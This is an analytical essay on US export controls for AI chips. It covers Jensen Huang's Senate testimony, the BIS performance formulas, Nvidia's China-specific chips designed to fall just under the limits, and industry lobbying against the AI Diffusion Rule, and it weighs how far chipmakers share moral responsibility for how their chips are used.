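# Chipmakers' resistance to export controls and chip-security rules, and what it adds to a supplier's responsibility

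## AI chips, export controls and shared blame: the background

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. The American companies that design these chips, Nvidia above all, have lobbied against limits on where they may sell, opposed bills that would require chips to be tracked after export, and released chips that fall just under the legal limit.

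On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Senators of both parties questioned him about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China and about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had resigned in November over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia had since reinstated him. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, told her colleagues that the main question was not the relationship but how Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him.

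### The chips and who supplies them

An AI chip does many simple calculations at the same time, which suits the arithmetic in AI models. Nvidia came to this market from computer games. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), its founders set out in 1993 to make graphics chips for PCs, and the company turned towards AI after 2012, when University of Toronto researchers used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs.

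Nvidia and its smaller rivals AMD and Intel design AI chips. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and depend mainly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductor production at over 90 percent as of 2023. TSMC needs machines from a few toolmakers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into computers and sell these to data centre owners, who use the computing power themselves or rent it out. A chip may therefore pass through four or five companies in as many countries before anyone trains a model on it.

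Governments try to control AI through chips because so few companies can make them. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, according to CSIS, and a newcomer would still have to find a factory able to produce it. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border, whereas anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it in minutes.

### How a US export control works

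The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. AI chips above certain performance limits fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Anyone sending such an item to a country the rule covers must first get a licence from BIS. The first of these rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a "presumption of denial" for most applications for China, which means that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can show why it should grant one. BIS has since moved to case-by-case review, without that presumption, for some chips.

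BIS sets numerical performance limits, mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A seller can get a chip's TPP from its data sheet, which makes the limit easy to apply but also easy to design around. The limits also apply to manufacturers abroad, because BIS claims authority under its "foreign direct product" rules over goods made with American technology. These include the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

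Other controls depend on the customer or the use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent AI chips in other countries instead of importing them. A seller now needs a licence to ship AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

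BIS also keeps a blacklist of companies called the Entity List. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies to add, and a listed company can receive American goods only under licence. In November 2026 they added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that the licence or rule does not allow. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) rightly stresses that the officials did not claim any diversion had happened.

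The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive wide discretion, so BIS can tighten or loosen a limit without a vote in Congress. Congress can take back that discretion by passing a law, and it prefers to do so through the annual defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA), which it has passed every year for more than half a century. A chip measure in that bill benefits from votes the bill would get anyway. A company that opposes the measure therefore has its best chance of stopping it earlier, while congressional leaders are still settling the text.

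### What the controls are for

In 2022, BIS justified the controls by saying that Chinese forces were using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the use of AI surveillance tools to track citizens without regard for their rights. BIS put less emphasis on the lead in AI, but it noted that China intended to become the world leader in the field by 2030 and said it meant to limit Chinese progress for uses contrary to American interests.

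Politicians have since made the lead in AI their first priority. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by saying that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to deny Chinese companies the computing power for the most capable AI models, called frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

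Only some of this concerns catastrophic risk, in the sense of harm that could kill people on a vast scale. Nuclear weapons design plainly does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed out in 2022 that it had already blacklisted four Chinese organisations involved with supercomputers that it believed served nuclear explosive work. Surveillance is a grave wrong of another kind. The lead in AI bears on catastrophic risk only if the world is safer when American companies build the most powerful systems first. Neither the background section of the 2022 rule nor *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement of its remote-access rule, mentions the danger that an AI system might escape its makers' control. Export controls would do little about that danger where the developer is American, since an American laboratory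 can buy the same chips without a licence. A company that resists export controls may add to what Chinese users can do, and that is the harm for which it might share the blame.

Nvidia accepts much of the official aim but disputes the means. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) agreed that America must win the AI competition and argued that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. On that view, losing a sale abroad can reduce the United States' lead. The argument applies much less well to the military aim, because a weapons laboratory benefits from a good chip whichever country designed it.

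### The main rules and bills

- October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the performance limits in a second rule, which Visual Compliance (2023) dates to the 25th.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips worldwide.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
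- May 2025: Senator Tom Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act, under which exporters would have to verify where their AI chips are.
- July 2025: The Trump administration reverses a restriction on sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for that market.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.
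- December 2025: Congress passes the defence bill without the GAIN AI Act, a chip-export measure that Nvidia had lobbied against.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- July 2026: Senator Jim Banks gets his AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, into the Senate's defence bill, as WBIW reports in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).
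- 19 November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access takes effect and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 25 November 2026: BIS publishes the rule that puts Megaspeed on the Entity List.
- 3 December 2026: Senator Scott backs a set of chip bills for the defence bill, a "significant endorsement" in the words of Politico, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes.

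Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, lists three bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. In mid-November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) had listed a fourth bill under consideration, the Remote Access Security Act. As of early December, Congress has not passed the defence bill.

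### What a lawful seller may already answer for

Complicity means sharing the blame for someone else's wrong by knowingly or culpably contributing to it. A merchant who sells fertiliser to a farmer has no part in a bombing across the country, but he does have a part if he sells it to the bomber, who has just asked him how to make it explode, even if the sale was legal. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give what the helper contributed and what he knew or should have known, but most accounts consider both.

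A chip supplier might obey every rule and never comment on what the rules should be. If its customers use the chips to forecast the weather, there is no wrong to share blame for. If a customer passes the chips to a weapons laboratory, the supplier has contributed to something bad, and its blame depends on the warning signs it had. One such sign is a young company ordering far more chips than its buildings can house. A supplier is at fault if it notices such a sign and ships anyway, or if it deliberately avoids noticing.

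Huang said that the government sets policy and Nvidia must "comply fully". On diversion, he told the senators he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. A company that never checked its customers could honestly say the same. US export law is stricter. A company that is aware of a high probability of diversion counts as knowing about it, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts. But Huang also described a team that vets customers and looks for warning signs, a new board committee on export controls, and software called Fleet Intelligence that should help detect smuggling.

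A supplier may also know that some of its chips are smuggled without knowing which ones. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A supplier with this knowledge owes more care than one without it, though it need not stop selling, just as a carmaker need not stop because some buyers will drive drunk. The usual excuse that the buyer would have found the goods elsewhere is also weaker for AI chips than for most products, because so few companies make them.

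A licence does not settle the moral question either. In the autumn of 2025, BIS would have reviewed an application to sell H200s to a Chinese company with a presumption of denial. By the end of January 2026, it would have reviewed the same application case by case. Neither the chip nor the uses that BIS feared in 2022 had changed in those months. A change of policy can move part of the responsibility to the officials who made it, and that is a real defence for a supplier who played no part in their decision.

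### Two suppliers

Many suppliers help shape the rules they sell under. Suppose two companies sell the same chips to the same customers, under the same licences and with the same checks. The first accepts the rules, while the second hires lobbyists to fight them, testifies against new limits and designs its next chip to sit just below the threshold. Some of the customers then do something terrible with the chips. Does the second company bear more blame than the first?

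If the lobbying fails, both companies keep selling under the same rule and the same harm follows, so any extra blame for the company that lobbied has to come from what it tried to do. If the lobbying succeeds, both sell more under the looser rule. The quiet company then profits from lobbying it took no part in, and the company that lobbied has helped bring about the other's extra sales as well as its own. The rule may also have been a bad one. CSIS makes a serious case that tracking features could give hackers a way into the chips while determined smugglers fake the location signal. A company that stops such a rule may leave the world safer than one that kept quiet.

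The comparison therefore needs a neutral term, so "resistance" here means any effort by a company to prevent, weaken, delay or design around a rule on its product. Obstruction is resistance that is wrongful because of its means, such as deceiving people, or its aim, such as defeating any rule that would work. Much resistance is not obstruction. BIS asked for public comments on its 2022 rule, and it is taking them on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027. A chipmaker that submits a comment arguing that the 12 million threshold is too low is resisting the rule at the government's invitation.

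At the hearing, Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China. If she can show that he knew the truth when he spoke, that is obstruction by dishonest means. A wrongful aim is harder to prove, because each of a company's objections may be reasonable on its own. The aim shows only in whether the company would accept any effective rule. The latest evidence on this partly favours Nvidia. Faisal reports that in the week of the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing, to run Fleet Intelligence, which can track chips for government audits. But Congress was by then close to making tracking compulsory, so Nvidia had little left to gain by resisting.

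## Chips redesigned to stay under the limits

Nvidia has twice redesigned its AI chips for China to fit new American limits, first after the October 2022 rule and again after the October 2023 rule. AMD and Intel also made versions of their chips for China. The designs were legal when they went on sale. Critics object that the chips kept much of the capability officials wanted to deny China, though this objection is stronger for some chips than others.

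### The 2022 limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that met two conditions. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS did not count traffic between a processor and its working memory toward the data rate. A chip below either threshold needed no licence under this rule.

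BIS evidently had in mind Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB/s. Officials had already told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed licences to send the A100 and the newer H100 to China.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links in the same way and called the result the H800. Lenovo Press lists one version of the H800 at 3,026 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same speed as the matching H100 in Cisco's copy of Nvidia's data sheet. Both figures assume that the chip can skip zeros in the data, which BIS does not count, so the speed that counts under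 the rule is half as high. Multiplying that speed by eight bits gives each chip a score of about 12,100, two and a half times the limit. The rule did not cover the H800 because its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600.

Nvidia made one other large cut, to the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers. The H100 in this comparison performs 26 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and the H800 only 0.8 trillion. Physicists use 64-bit arithmetic to simulate explosions and airflow, so this cut made the chip less useful to a weapons laboratory. The 4,800 test did not require it, but Nvidia may have made it because a separate control on supercomputers takes 64-bit speed into account.

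Slow links matter most in training. Engineers spread a large model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slower links leave each chip waiting longer. But engineers can recover much of the lost time by arranging the work so that less data has to travel. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this, and reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Intel's Gaudi 2 chip has 24 network ports, each carrying 100 gigabits per second in each direction, which adds up to exactly the 600 GB/s limit. The version that Intel launched in China in July 2023 had 21 ports, so it also stayed under the limit, at 525 GB/s.

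### The 2023 formulas

BIS changed the rule in October 2023, after learning that some chips outside it were nearly as good for training as the chips it restricted. It dropped the test of link speed, as The National Law Review noted at the time, and kept the test of computing power with a more exact formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

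TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the speed on a data sheet already includes the 2 in the formula. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

BIS also added a second measure:

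Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Without a density test, a buyer could combine many small chips, each under the TPP limit, into a machine as powerful as one built from restricted chips. The area used to calculate density includes all the logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, so a designer can lower a chip's density by starting with a large die and switching part of it off.

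BIS used these two measures to sort data-centre chips for China into three groups. Chips in the first group need a licence. Chips in the second can be exported without one if the seller notifies BIS, which then has 25 days to review the sale and can refuse it. This rule doesn't restrict the third group.

| TPP | Licence needed | Notice to BIS needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | never | never | always |
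| 1,600 to under 2,400 | density 5.92 or more | density 3.2 to under 5.92 | density under 3.2 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | density 5.92 or more | density 1.6 to under 5.92 | density under 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | always | – | never |

Nvidia then designed three more chips for China, the H20, the L20 and the L2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either way its TPP is 2,368, just 32 below the 2,400 threshold. The H20 belongs to the Hopper family, as do the H100 and H200, and EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, an unofficial specification page, lists the die's area as 814 square millimetres, which makes the H20's density 2.91.

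*GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the L20 at 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 1,912. Guru3D attributes the L20's reduced performance to the 4,800 threshold, but that cannot be the whole reason, since the chip's TPP is well under half that. The density limit explains it much better. The L20's AD102 die measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 3.14 against a limit of 3.2. The smaller L2 performs 193 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which keeps it below 1,600 TPP, where the density limit no longer applies.

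| Chip | TPP | Density | Nearest limit | Margin below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | density of 3.2 | about 2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | about 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

Margins this small under three different limits are very unlikely to be accidental. The usual description of these chips as "just under the legal limit" leaves out that a slightly faster H20, L20 or L2 would still not have needed a licence. It would have fallen into the middle group, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS and wait. By giving up the last few percent of performance, Nvidia avoided a review that could have ended in a refusal.

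Its rivals followed. AMD made the MI308, a reduced version of its MI300X, and Intel planned two China versions of its Gaudi 3.

### What the limits did not measure

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the raw computing power of one H100. But its memory is larger, at 96 gigabytes against 80, and faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35 for the best version of the H100. Its links match that version's speed of 900 gigabytes per second. BIS had dropped link speed from its criteria in 2023 and had never included memory speed.

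Memory speed matters because running a language model consists largely of reading its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. To produce each token, which is a word or part of one, the chip has to fetch the weights and do a little arithmetic with each. With a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, the H20 can read them all about 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times, so those are the most tokens per second each chip can produce for one user at a time. Both chips have more computing power than this requires, since at two operations per weight the H20 could do the arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens per second and the H100 for about 14,000.

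The H20 loses this advantage when many people use the model at once, because the chip can then read the weights once and apply them to every request. On the same figures, the H100 becomes faster at about 45 simultaneous requests. The H20 regains some of its advantage in long conversations, because the chip must also read the data it has stored for each one. Training reuses every weight across a large batch of text, so computing power usually matters more than memory speed, and the H20 performs poorly. But a Chinese company that already has a trained model could run it very well on H20s.

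### The warning and the licence requirement

Speaking about Nvidia's designs at a defence forum in December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." *We cannot let China get these chips* (Martin, 2023) reports that she acknowledged some chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" about lost revenue. She also complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* quotes another part of the speech, in which she said that government and industry had to reach a point where they could talk about the national security goal.

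She did not control the H20 the next day, or at any later point in office. The next administration did so sixteen months later. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's securities filing, it also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials were now controlling the features that Nvidia had kept. They cited the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025).

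Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but later reported $4.5 billion, for unsold stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy (NVIDIA, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. The loss was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and had few other buyers for it. The government let H20 sales resume that summer, on terms discussed later.

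One group, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, said that the Chinese company Tencent had already put H20s into a data centre where it trained a large model, and that this very probably broke the supercomputer rules. If so, Tencent would be responsible for the breach, and the H20's design would still be legal. But it would mean that chips with weak computing power were still worth using for training if a buyer had enough of them.

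In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator also put pressure on Nvidia, with a preliminary finding that it had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded chips. By the spring of 2026 Nvidia believed it could not design a competitive data-centre chip for China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve.

### Why a company may design to the line

Lawyers distinguish between evasion and avoidance. Hiding income is tax evasion, while openly arranging one's affairs to owe less is tax avoidance. A smuggler with false customs papers evades export controls, whereas Nvidia avoided them by redesigning its chips. Avoidance has respectable defenders, including Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote for the US Supreme Court in *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi* (1930) that the very meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can"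 without passing it.

The argument suits export controls well. When BIS publishes a limit, it tells sellers what they may sell as well as what they may not. The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* criticises Raimondo on this ground. If 2,368 is too close to 2,400, a company needs to know how far below the limit is enough. Nobody at the Commerce Department offered a lower number, and if someone had, it would have become the new limit. Chips also take years to develop, so a company cannot plan them around an official's displeasure.

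BIS had also described its aims in terms compatible with such sales. In the 2023 rule, it said it wanted focused controls that did not impair trade for civil uses. When a commenter suggested that good compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes "follow the rules as they are written" and could not replace regulation. BIS was arguing for more rules, but its reply implies that officials are responsible for deciding what is dangerous and companies for obeying the text, so a company that sells below the limit can say it is doing its part.

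A company also has some reason not to guess which legal sales are against the national interest. If Nvidia's engineers started deciding this, they would be making foreign policy without a mandate or access to intelligence reports. Less scrupulous competitors would take the sales that Nvidia refused, with no gain in safety.

### The spirit of the rule

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan argued in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) that companies can defeat a rule's purpose without breaking the rule. They called this creative compliance, and had in mind accountants who structured a company's debts to keep them off its balance sheet. More exact definitions of what is forbidden make it easier for advisers to find a way around the rule. Nvidia rejects the charge that it complies with the letter of the export rules but not their spirit.

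A chip's closeness to a limit is poor evidence that its maker violated the spirit of the law. A driver who does 69 miles per hour where the limit is 70 respects the spirit of the law, because the law is meant to restrain speed itself. Officials limit TPP, however, because it is a rough measure of how useful a chip is for dangerous work. A designer can lower a chip's TPP while keeping that usefulness, much as tobacco companies once designed cigarettes to give low readings on smoking machines. A fair test of a redesigned chip is therefore how much less useful it is to the buyer for dangerous work, regardless of how close it is to the limit.

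The H800 does badly on this test. Nvidia kept all the computing power that matters for AI and slowed the links by a third, which a skilled buyer could work around. Nvidia can reply that BIS deliberately restricted only chips with both high computing power and fast links, leaving powerful chips with slow links unrestricted. BIS probably wanted to exempt products such as gaming cards, but it is hard to believe that it also wanted to exempt a near copy of the H100, the best AI chip on the market, and Nvidia had good reason to know this.

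The H20 does much better, with 85% less computing power than the H100. The 2023 rule was mainly meant to control chips for AI training, and BIS worried about buyers who would train the most advanced models. A chip that is poor at training but good at running models largely meets that concern. But BIS had explained the controls in 2022 by citing military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance, and an army that uses AI for these purposes has to run models as well as train them. Nvidia withheld rather little of the performance needed to run them.

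Nvidia could in good faith prefer the narrower account of what BIS wanted, but after October 2023 it could not treat the question as settled. BIS had just said that it was adding the density test to prevent "technical workarounds", and it had created the notification procedure so that officials could review chips of middling power before they were exported. Nvidia placed all three of its new chips just below that group. If it was confident that they were harmless, it had little to fear from a 25-day review except that officials might disagree, and the review existed because they might.

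The H20 was a real product, and customers bought billions of dollars' worth of it knowing that it was weaker. That distinguishes it from the sham arrangements that courts sometimes disregard, which follow every word of a statute but have no purpose apart from avoiding it. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court disregarded a company that a taxpayer had set up for six days to reduce her tax on a transfer of shares. If Nvidia did wrong in selling the H20, it was by putting sales ahead of a danger that officials had described.

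### What officials knew

Nvidia was open about its redesigns. In November 2023 its finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of "solutions" for customers that would not trigger the restrictions, as Fortune (2023) reported. Within weeks Raimondo was criticising the company in public. The redesigns did not rely on deceit, unlike a case in which a manufacturer rigs a product to cheat an official test.

Openness also moves some of the responsibility to the government. From December 2023 to April 2025, officials knew about the H20 and could have restricted it by letter, as they eventually did. They may have judged the chip acceptable, in which case Nvidia's defence is strong for as long as that decision stood. Or they may have been slow because they lacked the staff to study it, which Raimondo's remark about her budget makes plausible. In that case the defence is much weaker, because Nvidia cannot treat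 a regulator's delay as approval.

A supplier that redesigns a chip each time officials close a gap can legally supply a good deal of computing power before they close the next one. BIS warned in the 2023 rule that even six months' notice of the first controls would have given Chinese buyers substantial time to stockpile. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China without a licence until 23 October 2023, about a year after the first rule, when officials told the company that the new licence requirement applied to those chips immediately. Buyers did not have to return the chips they already had.

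Raimondo's threat to move the line overnight was also less unfair than it sounded. It did fall short of the standard Lon Fuller set in *The Morality of Law* (1964), that a government owes people rules they can know in advance and that don't change too often to plan by. But she was not proposing to punish anyone for chips already sold, and she gave Nvidia more than a year's warning that a chip like the H20 might lose its market. Nvidia had a right to gamble by building up billions of dollars of stock anyway, but that choice leaves it little reason to complain about the charge it took in 2025.

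A company unsure whether its chip needed a licence could also ask the Commerce Department. AMD did so in early 2024, according to Bloomberg, when it sought clearance for a chip it had cut down for China. Officials told AMD that the chip was still too powerful to export without a licence. AMD lost a product it had designed to comply with the rules, which explains why companies prefer not to ask. But asking also let officials decide before any chips had shipped.

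## The campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls to the whole world. Chipmakers, cloud companies and their trade associations publicly opposed the rule, and in May the Trump administration dropped it just before companies had to comply.

### What the rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required sellers to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also wanted the largest AI training sites to stay in places with a low risk of diversion.

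BIS sorted countries into three groups, or tiers. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips for use in those countries without a cap, provided they certified that they would not pass them on. For China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, the existing strict controls stayed in place. About 150 countries fell in between, among them India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Buyers there had four ways to get chips:

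| Route | Limit in TPP or share | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | about 50,000 |
| Approved national data-centre company | 633 million per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved global data-centre company | 25% of its computing power across all these countries, 7% in any one | no fixed number |

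A government could double its country's cap by giving security assurances. Only companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for the global approval, and American ones had to keep at least half of their computing power at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the national companies' allowances about twelve months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced training to need. Chips for approved companies did not count towards a country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

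BIS also required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the weights were published or the model was weaker than the best published one. It would normally refuse licences for exports outside the allied group. No model had yet reached the threshold, according to the law firm Steptoe. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

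### The opponents

Oracle, which rents out computing power, attacked the plan before BIS published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Oracle executive Glueck (2024) ranked it below the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for an encryption chip that officials would hold a key to. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) wrote on 5 January that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent. Nvidia and Microsoft had also lobbied against it without success, according to Dangor (2025), in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*.

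On 13 January, the day the rule was announced, six trade associations asked President Biden to stop issuing last-minute rules. They complained of "faulty assumptions and incomplete data" in their letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). One of the six, the Information Technology Industry Council, had already asked congressional leaders to overturn the rule if Trump did not.

Microsoft's opposition was milder. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the caps and the middle tier but keep the security standards for data centres, which Microsoft could expect to meet more easily than a small competitor could. The subtitle of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) includes the phrase "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears".

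Nvidia's statement of 13 January was the most sweeping. In it, Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, made four main complaints, some better founded than others.

### Secrecy and haste

Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The published document was 168 pages long, and Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025) suggests that he had seen a different version. If so, the drafting was less secret than he implied. The remark about legislative review is also misleading, since BIS does not need a vote in Congress to issue such rules.

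Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that her department had "taken pains" to consult, and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan described eight months of meetings that took account of companies' views, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. But BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without a published draft for the public to criticise first. Private meetings mostly reach companies that already have people in Washington, so a hospital in Warsaw or a small cloud company in Bangalore would have learned the details only when the rule came out.

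Nvidia's complaint about the process was sound but overstated. One official defended the speed by saying American models were only six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that a delay would let buyers stockpile chips, as Huawei had done before earlier controls. That is a good reason for not giving notice, but a weaker excuse for publishing the rule in the last week of a presidency, after a year of preparation. Still, BIS gave companies 120 days to comment before they had to comply, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense he understood the comment period was longer because of industry's concerns.

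### Competitiveness

Nvidia also said the rule would squander America's technological lead. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues in more detail that a country unsure of getting enough American chips will invest in other suppliers, including Chinese ones, and that American companies will then lose the sales that pay for their next generation of chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* adds that the rule would have given middle-tier countries a reason to turn to openly published models, since it did not restrict them, and that China was the most prolific supplier of these models.

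Some of the caps were hard to justify. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. Nineteen members of NATO were in the middle tier. The association's warning that a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole cap was less convincing, because the largest American cloud companies could apply for the global approval, and chips covered by it didn't count toward the cap.

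Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, replied to the companies that Nvidia had "done just fine" under export controls because demand for AI chips was so strong (Combs, 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*). He added that Chinese chips had not caught up. This is a fair answer about short-term revenue, because as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a cap in one country mostly sends the chips to another. But Buchanan was drawing on experience with controls aimed mainly at China, and the companies feared what 150 other countries would do over many years.

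Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, made a similar argument about China, saying that its drive for home-grown technology had begun before the controls and that nothing Washington did was speeding it up (The National, 2025). India and the UAE had no long-standing programme to replace American chips, so his argument does not establish what they would have done. The government withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody can measure the damage. Oracle's 80 percent figure is hard to believe because large American cloud companies could still have put up to half of their computing power abroad under the rule.

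### Ordinary computers

Finkle said the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". Raimondo said officials had been "crystal clear that this does not apply to gaming chips", according to NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech*. The rule's text mostly supports her. Its worldwide licence requirement covered any chip above the performance limits, including the fastest gaming cards. But BIS extended an existing exception so that, without applying for a licence, sellers could ship chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group.

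Nvidia may have been relying on an earlier draft, but the Semiconductor Industry Association did not have that excuse when it repeated in April that the caps and licences applied to consumer products.

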